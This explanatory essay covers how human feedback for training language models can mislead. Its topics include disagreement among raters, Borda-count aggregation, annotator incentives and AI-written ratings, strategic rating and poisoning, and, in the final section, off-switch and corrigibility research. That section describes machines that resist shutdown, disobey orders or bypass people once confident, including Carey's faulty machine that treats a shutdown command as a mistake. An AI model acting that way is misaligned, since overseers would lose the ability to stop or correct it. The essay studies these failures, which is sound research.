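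Experts can also agree with one another and still miss what matters to the people concerned. In one dataset that Kumar and colleagues used, people seeking support had rated how the replies made them feel. The experts agreed fairly well (average kappa 0.60), but on six of the questions their ratings barely matched those of the support-seekers (0.11). Untrained crowdworkers did better (0.33), though Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers and support-seekers both simply rated generously. Even so, agreement among experts is weak evidence that they have judged correctly how a reply feels to the person who receives it.

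### How a majority can hide a strong preference

Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, separates errors, such as slips of attention, from differences that arise because several answers are plausible. Pooling treats the two alike. When the differences are genuine, comparisons also lose how much each person cares, which a larger sample can't recover.

Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer answer A to answer B, and 40% strongly prefer B:

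| Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 |

If everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model then gives A a score about 0.41 higher than B's. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, training with an optimisation pressure of $\beta = 5$ raises A's share to 88%. The average value of the answers people receive falls from 0.77 to 0.64, even though the feedback was accurate and sincere.

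More anonymous votes between two answers would not reveal the problem, because the votes would be identical if the majority cared a great deal and the minority hardly at all. In that case, A would be by far the better answer.

People's inconsistency can recover some of the lost information. Someone with a slight preference may pick the answer they like less fairly often, while someone with a strong preference rarely will. If the 40% always choose B, A wins only when the other 60% choose it more than 83% of the time. This kind of noise is useful because it depends on how much people care, unlike noise from boredom or fatigue.

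The example also assumes that one person's 0.9 means the same as another's, which no rating scale can ensure. And a higher average isn't necessarily fairer. Someone who thinks every person should have one vote, however strongly they feel, could defend choosing A.

### Pooled comparisons as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what standard preference learning computes when people differ in ways the developer can't see. It ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores a candidate by how many rivals each voter places below it. For $m$ answers, and with each score scaled to lie between 0 and 1, this is

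$$B(y) = \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y')$$

where $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$. The result assumes plenty of data and that every pair is equally likely to come up for comparison.

An answer's average value is the mean of how much each person values it. Its Borda count can be written as the average, over people, of the share of other answers each person values less. If a person finds most answers middling and a few very good or very bad, an answer that improves from good to superb passes few others, so its count rises little. The Borda count therefore gives strong feelings too little weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of low-income students who badly want information about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for students. Preference learning gives their need too little weight because they are a minority.

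With only two answers, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote. With more, it depends on which other answers are in the running. Add a third answer to the example, C, which everyone finds slightly worse than B:

| Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 70% |
| C | 0.8 | 0.9 | 20% |

B now has the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B, and most people still prefer A to each of the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other option head-to-head. Here the failure happens to select the answer with the higher average value, but adding a near-copy of A instead of C would have helped A.

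The model generates the answers that raters compare, so the answers change as training changes the model, whereas the candidates in an election are fixed before anyone votes. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the model was generating when the developer collected the votes.

The Borda count and average value can agree. In a talk on the result, *Preference Learning in Alignment*, one of the researchers notes that under some conditions comparisons put answers in the same order as the underlying values. A developer who has only the comparisons can't easily check whether those conditions hold.

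### Four remedies and what they assume

Plank divides methods for handling disagreement into those that resolve it into one label and those that keep it. Weighting raters by reliability belongs to the first kind, and the other remedies below belong to the second. They would treat the example with two answers differently:

| Remedy | What it assumes | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weight raters by estimated reliability | Each comparison has one right answer, and raters err independently | Chooses A, with more confidence than the vote justifies |
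| Predict a distribution of scores | The data reveal how widely people's values vary | Can choose B, if the developer wants to avoid answers that some people find worthless |
| Treat groups as separate objectives | People fall into groups with similar preferences | Allows A or B, and chooses B if the worst-off group has priority |
| Keep several acceptable answers | People can say which answers they would accept | Keeps B, and also A if a majority is enough |

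### Weighting raters by reliability

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, state their main assumption openly, which is that every comparison has a true preference that nobody observes. They add that it is a statistical device for combining votes and need not be objectively correct. Their method estimates the true preferences and the annotators' reliability together:

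1. Guess the true preference in each comparison from the votes.
2. Estimate how often each annotator gives each verdict when the guess is A, B or a tie.
3. Revise the guesses, relying more on annotators who usually match them, and repeat until the results settle.

The revision in the third step uses

$$P(t \mid \text{votes}) \;\propto\; p_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$$

where $t$ is a possible true preference and $p_t$ is how common it is overall. $C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$ is the chance that annotator $j$ gives the verdict $y_j$ when $t$ is true. Multiplying these chances together is correct only if annotators make their mistakes independently.

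If several annotators share a misconception, the method can discount the judgments of those who are right. Suppose three generalists and two specialists judge 100 pairs of medical answers. They agree on 70, but on the other 30 the generalists prefer a confidently worded wrong answer and the specialists prefer the correct one.

The first guesses follow the majority, so the generalists appear to be right every time and the specialists 70% of the time. If we set the generalists' accuracy at 99% to allow for an occasional slip, the formula turns a three-to-two vote into odds of more than 100,000 to one in favour of the wrong answer. Further rounds don't correct this, because an explanation in which two people are often wrong fits the votes better than one in which three are.

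The psychiatrists' scores for boundaries have the same structure. A and B gave similar averages and C's average differed, so this method would probably rate C as the least reliable, even though C's standard was close to the written rubric.

Huang and colleagues reduce the damage by giving contested comparisons less weight in training, though never less than half the full weight. They also drop comparisons that their method classifies as ties. The share of ties rose from 12% under simple averaging to 29% in one dataset and 32% in another. Some of these were surely pairs of equally good answers, but others may have been the questions that divided people most, and the model learns nothing from those.

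Adding the method to Direct Preference Optimization raised a small Llama model's win rate on one test of chat quality from 35.6% to 38.3%, after correcting for the length of answers. Most other results also improved, and a few fell slightly. The tests use AI judges, so the gains don't show whether the models became better for the annotators whom the method overruled. Huang and colleagues also found that most annotators with very low reliability scores had rated too few items for a good estimate. One dataset didn't record who gave each rating, so the researchers treated each position in the list of ratings as if it were one person.

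Reliability weighting makes the most sense for factual questions on which some annotators are careless. Developers can also mix in questions with known answers and measure reliability on those. This would give the specialists in the example the weight they deserve, provided that some of those questions test for the misconception.

### Keeping the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range is a sign that an answer may please some people and fail others, but it doesn't show the reason. Careless raters and a divided public can both produce a 60–40 split, and these two causes require opposite responses.

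*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the preferences of different groups as separate goals. It looks for Pareto-optimal policies, where no change could make one group better off without making another worse off. This rules out answers that are worse for everybody, such as C in the three-answer example. It can't choose between A and B, because each is one group's favourite, so someone still has to decide how much each group counts.

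The groups may also be hard to find. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue that developers need preferences over three answers, not just two, to identify hidden differences. A single choice between two answers reveals only one fact about a person, while a choice among three can show which preferences go together, such as whether people who like brief answers also like blunt ones.

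Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their outlook before they begin, so that each score can be labelled with it. A crisis line could then favour experts whose approach suits its callers. This is harder for a general chatbot, since the next user might be curious or in danger. Jafari and colleagues also recommend treating disagreement as a warning, with more cautious behaviour or human review for the topics on which experts differ most. That would be useful even if nobody settles which expert is right.

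The last remedy is to let raters accept as many answers as they like, as Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) did in *Hidden Consensus*. One person may say Malaysia became independent in 1957, when Malaya did, and another may say 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Twenty Malaysians judged three AI answers to each of 107 questions about local life, with three people per question. For 79% of the questions, more than one answer was acceptable to at least two of the three raters, so choosing a single winner would have discarded an answer that most of them accepted.

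That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. Accepting answers at random at that rate would still have left about 80% of the questions with more than one majority-approved answer. The reasons participants wrote are better evidence. On whether to show solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three accepted a pragmatic answer, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

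RLHF discards the runner-up only when the answers' scores differ and the optimisation pressure is strong enough. Asking raters which answers are acceptable would avoid creating score differences where people see none. This suits a question about grief, which can have several good answers, better than one about drug doses, where a wrong dose should not count as acceptable even if most raters approve it.

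Plank urges researchers to publish each annotator's labels, not just the pooled result, because the individual labels can't be recovered from it. Researchers can easily do this in controlled studies, but separate labels don't reveal disagreement when only one person judged each answer, as is usual in a live product.

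## The incentives of the people who give feedback

A rater can know which answer is better and still report the other one. The fourth of the seven assumptions is that raters report sincerely. Whether it holds depends on what they gain by being honest as well as on what they can judge. Most insincere ratings probably come from people saving time. Others may come from people trying to please whoever checks their work or to pull the model towards their own opinions.

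### When care pays

Reading two long answers and checking their facts takes effort, and the employer can't see whether an annotator has made it. An annotator who thinks only about money will take care over an item if

$$c\,\big(p_{\text{care}} - p_{\text{guess}}\big)\,L \;>\; E$$

Here $c$ is the chance that someone checks the item. The chances of passing the check are $p_{\text{care}}$ after careful work and $p_{\text{guess}}$ after a quick guess. $L$ is what the annotator loses by failing, and $E$ is the cost of the extra effort. As an invented example, suppose reviewers check 5% of items, careful work passes 95% of the time, a guess passes 60% of the time, and a failure costs the annotator $10. Careful work then saves the annotator 0.05 × 0.35 × $10, or 17.5 cents, per item on average, before subtracting $E$.

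*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour. At that rate, 17.5 cents pays for 42 seconds of work. More than half of the workers who had a set time for each task felt it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly got tasks they lacked the training for. The union campaigns on behalf of these workers, so its respondents may be unhappier than most.

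A tight time limit also makes care less effective. If careful but hurried work passes only 75% of checks, care is worth 7.5 cents in the same example. One rater who worked on Google's Gemini models told the Guardian that the time for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which the rater had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words each (reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, 2025). Google replied that such ratings "do not directly impact" its models but help it measure how well its systems work (quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*), though rushed ratings would still distort that measurement.

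Employers can give annotators a reason to be careful by mixing golden questions, which have known answers, in with the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse a company that pays a bonus to annotators who pass a test made of such questions. They find that the golden questions must have clear answers, because on a question that splits people evenly, a careful annotator matches the answer key only half the time, as often as someone guessing between two answers. The golden questions must also look like the others, or annotators will be careful only on those.

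Adding golden questions helps less than expected because annotators adjust their effort. Suppose the bonus requires 80% correct. With ten questions, luck matters, so a sensible annotator aims well above 80%. With a thousand, the score is close to the annotator's true accuracy, so someone capable of 95% can relax to just over 80%. Even if the company moves the pass mark in response, the gap between its results and what it could achieve by observing effort directly shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of golden questions. If annotators didn't adjust their effort, the uncertainty in the test would shrink exponentially.

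The form of the bonus also matters. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, prove that when pay rises in proportion to measured quality, the shortfall shrinks like $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of checks. Quadrupling the checks then cuts the shortfall to a quarter, while under an all-or-nothing bonus it would fall to a little under half. They also doubt that comparing annotators with an expert works well for preferences, since an annotator who disagrees may just have different tastes. They propose checking whether each annotator's own answers are consistent. This is fairer to people with unusual tastes, but someone who always picks the longer answer would also look very consistent.

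Such a shortcut does more harm than coin-flipping, because if thousands of hurried annotators share it, the reward model learns it as a preference.

### Guessing what the designers think

Any check needs an answer key, and usually the designers or their reviewers write it. Suppose an annotator thinks answer B is better but sees a 70% chance that the key says A. Reporting A raises the annotator's chance of passing a check from 30% to 70%. With the same 5% checking rate and $10 penalty, honestly reporting B costs the annotator 20 cents on average, slightly more than the annotator gained by being careful in the first example.

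According to *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021), people who post tasks on crowdsourcing sites typically score workers on how well their labels match the intended ones, even when the instructions are unclear. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) describes fieldwork at two companies that labelled images. Both followed their clients' expectations in every project the researchers observed, and quality checks pushed workers further towards those expectations. The workers mostly didn't mind. They assumed clients knew best how to label the data, and their own impressions usually matched the labels.

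Good pay doesn't necessarily stop annotators from rushing or guessing what researchers want to hear. In *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), the creators of a dataset of toxic comments say they paid well above the minimum and told annotators the purpose of the work, but still thought it inevitable that some would "simply give answers they think we want as quickly as possible".

In Coyne's extension role, annotators stand in for the designers, so their job is to guess what the designers think. The same guessing is harmful when the designers want evidence about something else, such as what the public finds offensive. If a thousand annotators have all learned to predict the same answer key, they supply roughly one opinion, and their high agreement looks like independent confirmation of it.

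Golden questions with obvious answers put less pressure on honest annotators, because annotators and designers will usually agree on the answers. But such questions give annotators no reason to take care over contested items.

### Annotators who use AI

An annotator can also save effort by asking a chatbot. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a September article for the technology news site 404 Media, describes this practice among contractors who work on OpenAI's models. Cox obtained internal documents and spoke to three of the contractors, who are anonymous because their employers don't let them talk to the press. A fourth had trained models for various AI companies.

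| Finding | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Projects can include more than ten thousand contractors | One internal document |
| People who review other contractors' work may not use AI or AI detectors | An internal document; all three contractors confirmed the ban on AI |
| Employers have dismissed people for using AI | Anonymous contractors, one of whom shared what they presented as a termination letter |
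| Dismissals for AI use happen "all the time" | One anonymous contractor |
| A contractor chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst | That contractor's own anonymous account |

Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. This supports the contractors' account but doesn't show how many people Mercor has removed. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to the article excerpt in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

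The ban on detectors is justified because they are unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and they may not tell a suspect which clue raised suspicion. These clues work best on written explanations. A contractor who only clicks on the better of two answers leaves no prose to inspect, so one who pastes both answers into a chatbot and waits a few minutes before clicking would be very hard to catch.

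Researchers who collect written answers online have met the same problem. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had run such studies, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. The rate was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the others had missed them. Six of the 44 kept the suspect answers in their data without marking them. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in the survey itself.

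Estimates of how many crowdworkers use AI are older and rougher. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 study that estimated that 30–40% of crowdworkers used AI to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific said they used it to answer open-ended questions. Neither figure measures how often annotators use AI to choose between answers.

When annotators submit a chatbot's verdicts as their own, the developer pays for human judgment and doesn't know that it got something else, even though AI verdicts can be better than human ones. Copied verdicts can also make the data look more reliable. Suppose 30% of annotators submit the same chatbot's choices, and every other pair of annotators agrees 72% of the time. Measured agreement then rises from 72% to about 74.5%.

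The contractor who picked the worst answers probably did less harm. They doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of others were also rating, and a simple calculation supports this. If one rater in a hundred reversed every choice, an answer that should win 80% of comparisons would win 79.4%.

### Raters who want to change the model

Some raters may care more about how the model behaves than about the money. A rater with strong political views could exaggerate them to pull the model in that direction, and the rules for combining ratings can reward this.

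Standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, the share of comparisons they win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Siththaranjan and colleagues' finding that annotators can gain by misreporting under this rule. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, B won 70% of its comparisons and A won 60%, so B came first even though 60% of raters liked A best. Those raters all put C last, but if they all claim to prefer C to B, B's share falls to 40% and A wins. It would be enough for slightly more than a fifth of all raters to misreport in this way.

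In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study methods that learn each rater's values separately. One of these methods then picks the policy with the highest average value. Their proof that raters can manipulate it uses an example with two raters and two unnamed qualities, which could be brevity and warmth. The first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth.

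| Answer | Value to rater 1 | Value to rater 2 | True average | Average if rater 1 claims to dislike warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Rater 1 gets B instead of A by pretending to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity. As a result, rater 1 gains 0.25 and rater 2 loses 0.5. In the worst case, one dishonest rater can destroy nearly all the value of the policy, however many raters there are, by exaggerating an opinion about a quality that nobody cares much about.

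A method is strategy-proof if no rater can do better by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategy-proof method with $k$ raters can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best achievable average value, which is 2.5% for 40 raters. This follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting, which implies that a strategy-proof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one rater fails if everyone else wants the opposite, and two fixed options may both be bad.

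This is a worst case, and the loss can be much smaller. Random dictatorship is a strategy-proof rule that picks a rater at random and chooses their favourite. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) includes it among the rules it studies. In the brevity example, it would choose A and B half the time each, for an average value of about 0.44 instead of 0.5.

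Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that uses medians. If three raters want a warmth of 2, 5 and 9, the median is 5, and it stays at 5 if the third rater claims to want 100. The average would jump from 5.3 to 35.7. Their method works as follows:

1. Estimate how much each rater values each quality, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median across raters, one quality at a time.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the most pessimistic values within those margins.

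The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. With enough raters and enough comparisons from each, the policy approaches the best one.

These guarantees depend on the strong assumptions that each rater's values are a weighted sum of known qualities and that the policy can set each quality independently. The second assumption fails when qualities conflict, since an answer can't be both very short and very thorough. A median can also fail to reflect some people's strong needs. If a quarter of raters badly want information about student aid and the rest are indifferent, the median weight on it is zero.

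None of this theory shows that annotators manipulate their ratings this way. One contractor among ten thousand on a project has little influence, probably doesn't know how the developer combines the ratings, and may never use the finished model. One rater can more easily sway a small panel. In a panel of three experts, a member who thinks an answer deserves a 3 but gives it a 1 lowers the average by two thirds of a point.

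Deliberate poisoning is the extreme case, in which someone supplies false feedback to make a model misbehave. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish it from strategic rating, because a strategic rater wants a model that suits them rather than a broken one. Defences against poisoning usually assume that some share of the ratings is corrupt and limit how much those ratings can affect the result.

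### Paying for honesty without an answer key

Economists have looked for ways to reward honest reports when nobody knows the right answer. Most of their schemes are forms of peer prediction, which pays raters according to how well their reports relate to those of other raters. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) gives the example of paying each hospital for the information its labels share with another hospital's. Lying or guessing can only reduce that shared information, so a hospital earns the most by reporting honestly.

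A simple payment scheme pays two raters based on how often they agree on the same item, minus how often their verdicts on different items match. Suppose the first of two answers is better half of the time, and careful raters spot the better one 80% of the time. Two careful raters agree on 68% of shared items, and their verdicts on different items match 50% of the time, so each scores 0.18. A rater who flips a coin scores 0. Two raters who always press "first" also score 0, because their verdicts always match, whether the items are the same or different.

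The weakness is that raters can agree about something other than quality. If both always choose the longer answer, and the first answer is longer half of the time, they agree on every shared item and their answers to different items match half of the time. They therefore score 0.5, nearly three times as much as the careful pair, for almost no work. Two raters who copy the same chatbot's verdicts could do as well. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) calls it a major problem that some dishonest strategies pay more than honesty, and adjusts the payments so that honesty earns more than any other stable pattern of behaviour in its model.

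Most schemes also guarantee only that honesty gives the best score on average. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that this may not be enough when pay isn't proportional to the score. Suppose an honest rater always scores 6, while a dishonest one scores 0 or 10 with equal chances. The honest rater has the higher average, 6 against 5, but if a bonus requires a score of 8, only the dishonest rater can earn it. Zhang and colleagues therefore require that honesty give at least as good a chance as dishonesty of passing every possible threshold. They found that no existing scheme did this without strong assumptions, and designed one that does for questions with two possible verdicts.

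Another common assumption is that raters start with the same beliefs about how likely each verdict is. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) calls this unrealistic and proves that it isn't needed when the pool of participants is large and varied. However, the paper applies the idea to language models judging one another, not to paid people.

Spot checks may be better where they are possible. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) compared many peer-prediction schemes with a simpler one, in which a trusted evaluator checks a few reports and the raters get full pay for the rest. The simpler scheme gave stronger incentives and needed fewer checks. It is much like the 5% checks in the first example, so it also rewards raters for guessing what the evaluator thinks.

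Schemes that don't use money reward honest raters with influence. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers workers who compete for lasting influence over a model as well as for pay. Influence would mean little to someone who took the job for the money, but it might appeal to experts or members of a public panel.

### What vendors and laboratories gain

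Most annotators work for a vendor, which has its own interests. Someone who works with Google's raters estimated to The Nation (2025) that seven to ten contractors may together supply Google with up to 12,000 such workers. A vendor earns money by delivering data, and the laboratory can't easily tell which annotators did good work. *How Humans Help LLMs* notes that the finished model's performance reveals little about any one annotator, because it depends on data from many people and can only be measured late.

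The vendor therefore decides how large the penalty $L$ is. The magazine Inc. obtained documents about a Scale AI programme that supplied expert work for Google in 2023 and 2024. Futurism recounts that contributors filled the programme with gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT, and in many cases still got paid. If spam earns the same as careful work, $L$ is zero and contributors have no financial reason to be careful.

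Strict enforcement can lead to wrongful bans, which weaken the incentive to work honestly because a careful annotator who may lose the job anyway has less reason to be careful. TechRepublic reported in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* that spreadsheets Scale AI left open to the public labelled contractors as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and also listed people the company had banned by mistake.

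Vendors also serve competing laboratories and learn what each is working on. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was ending its work with Scale AI days after Meta, a rival, had invested billions of dollars in Scale and hired its founder. The timing suggests a conflict of interest, but OpenAI had already begun to wind down the relationship and said Scale supplied only a small fraction of its data.

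Laboratories lose the most from bad data, so they have good reason to look for it. But they also have deadlines, and they write the instructions and answer keys, so a check that shows annotators agree with them is easy and reassuring. Confidentiality agreements make outside checks difficult. As a result, most public knowledge of these programmes comes from leaked documents and people who risk their jobs by talking.

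Specialists who give feedback can have a stake in the result. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a better-paid workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. In the union's survey, 36% of data workers believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs. A lawyer who decides whether a chatbot should answer a legal question or recommend hiring a lawyer has an obvious interest in the decision. The survey didn't measure whether such interests affect ratings.

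### What selection and training can achieve

The effort formula describes someone who cares only about money, but many annotators care about the work. The rater who complained about the 15-minute limit had enjoyed helping Gemini give better answers. People like this will be careful without being watched, as long as they have time.

The risk of dismissal also makes carelessness cost more than a $10 penalty alone would. Suppose each failed check raises the chance of losing the job by one percentage point, and losing it costs four weeks' pay at $15 an hour and the survey's median of 29 hours a week, or $1,740. Each failure then costs another $17.40, and care in the first example becomes worth 48 cents an item, or nearly two minutes' pay.

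Some direct evidence supports using golden questions to select annotators. Liu and colleagues tested theirs on 90 annotators from Prolific, using a reward model to find comparisons with clear answers. Annotators who got all the golden questions right were also more accurate on the other items than the rest. The gap was larger than for the usual attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option, which are easy to spot. The experiment shows that golden questions can identify better annotators, but not that a bonus would make the others improve. A reward model may also be most confident where one answer is longer or better presented, so annotators who rely on those features could pass.

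Carefully combining several people's labels can make up for modest individual skill. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which non-experts' combined labels were as good as experts' on several language tasks. The non-experts couldn't yet use chatbots to do the labeling, so their mistakes were more likely to be independent.

The best case for supervising annotators is the Reddit summary project, whose model wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones. The project paid annotators by the hour, which removes the reward for rushing as long as nobody times each task. Annotators also practised on shared examples and talked through hard cases with the researchers. A programme with ten thousand contractors could copy the hourly pay and the shared examples, but its researchers couldn't have those conversations with everyone.

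## Corrections and shutdown commands as evidence

A rating usually comes after the work is finished, from someone with little at stake. A person who stops a program halfway through deleting files is objecting to something it is still doing, so corrections seem like safer evidence than preferences. A correction can give a program new information, because a program designed to do what people want would have acted differently if it had predicted the objection. It can also prevent harm even if the program learns nothing from it.

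### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, put this idea in mathematical form. A machine wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It has three options:

1. Act at once, without giving the person a chance to intervene.
2. Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. Tell the person what it plans to do, and let them allow it or switch the machine off.

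If the person always decides correctly, letting them decide is never worse for the machine than its other options, because only good actions go ahead. The machine therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working, even though nobody has told it to obey. It treats being switched off as evidence that the action was bad. A power cut caused by lightning would provide no such evidence, so the machine would have no reason to allow it.

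Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. Deferring to a person who always judges correctly is worth 6, because they stop the action when it is bad, and stopping it is worth 0. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth $6 - 10e$. This is more than 2 only if $e$ is below 0.4.

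More generally, let $p$ be the machine's estimate of the chance that the action is good. If $p$ is at least one half, deferring is better than acting when

$$10(p - e) > 10(2p - 1), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad e < 1 - p$$

The machine should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time | Deferring pays if the person's error rate is below |
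|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | 1% |

A machine that defers to people because they are reliable will therefore defer less as it grows more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified. In the third row, a machine that is 95% sure ignores the person, which gains 0.5 if the true chance is 95% but loses 3 if it is only 60%.

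Sometimes the machine should ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But adults make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and a fixed error rate leaves this out. For a machine whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula for the advantage of deferring over the best alternative:

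$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the machine's estimate of the action's value. $\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi]$ measures how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and $\Pr(C)$ is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the person's judgment, and the second is what the machine would lose if the person overruled it at random. A machine with no uncertainty has $\sigma^2 = 0$, so it gains nothing from asking.

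Designers could keep the machine deferential by making it less certain than the evidence justifies. In the simulations, this made the machine less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the two know different things

The basic game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In the paper's example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user can observe whether the computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the machine can observe whether the code it has obtained is legacy code for 1.0 or modern code for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

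| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the machine always asks, a sensible user refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average value of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the machine asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking, since the worst result there is mild. So a machine may have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person.

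If the machine in this example could tell the user which code it had, the user would make the right choice every time, for an average value of 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that in some games, partial measures such as giving the person more information or letting the machine send a limited message make the machine defer less.

They also point out that the original result holds only if giving feedback places no burden on the person. At 95% confidence, even a perfect judge adds only 0.5 to the value of the action, so an interruption isn't worthwhile if its burden exceeds 0.5. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, also argues that a machine might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn the person's actual preferences.

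### When a wrong model makes disobedience harmful

A robot that receives many orders can use them to estimate what the person wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that estimates the person's preferences from all the orders so far and acts on that estimate. It proves that an ideal version of the second robot does at least as well on average, and better if the person sometimes makes mistakes. In simulations, a simpler version grew less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. It took longer to learn what people wanted if they made more mistakes, but those people eventually gained more from it.

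The result can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a shopping robot's model includes price and delivery time but not allergies. When its owner keeps rejecting a cheap, quickly delivered snack that contains peanuts, the robot can only treat the rejections as mistakes. In the simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than they needed to be but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err toward richer models and, for now, toward obedience.

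They also propose a check in which the robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and tests whether its estimate of the person's preferences from each order alone would have led it to follow that order. With a good model it nearly always would, so a low rate suggests that the model is missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. The check helped robots whose models were missing features and didn't hurt the others.

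*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that this check would miss. Suppose a machine represents a better action and a worse one as the same action. It predicts the person's orders perfectly and passes the check, but then chooses the worse action every time.

Carey's main example is a sign error in the machine's code. A safe action is worth 1. A risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal chances, depending on preferences that only the person knows. In one machine out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus for a minus, so the −50 becomes +54. The faulty machine therefore values the risky action at 2 or 54, both better than 1. No order can change its choice, and it has to treat a shutdown command as one of the person's rare mistakes. The loss of 50 occurs 5% of the time, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the game can otherwise earn.

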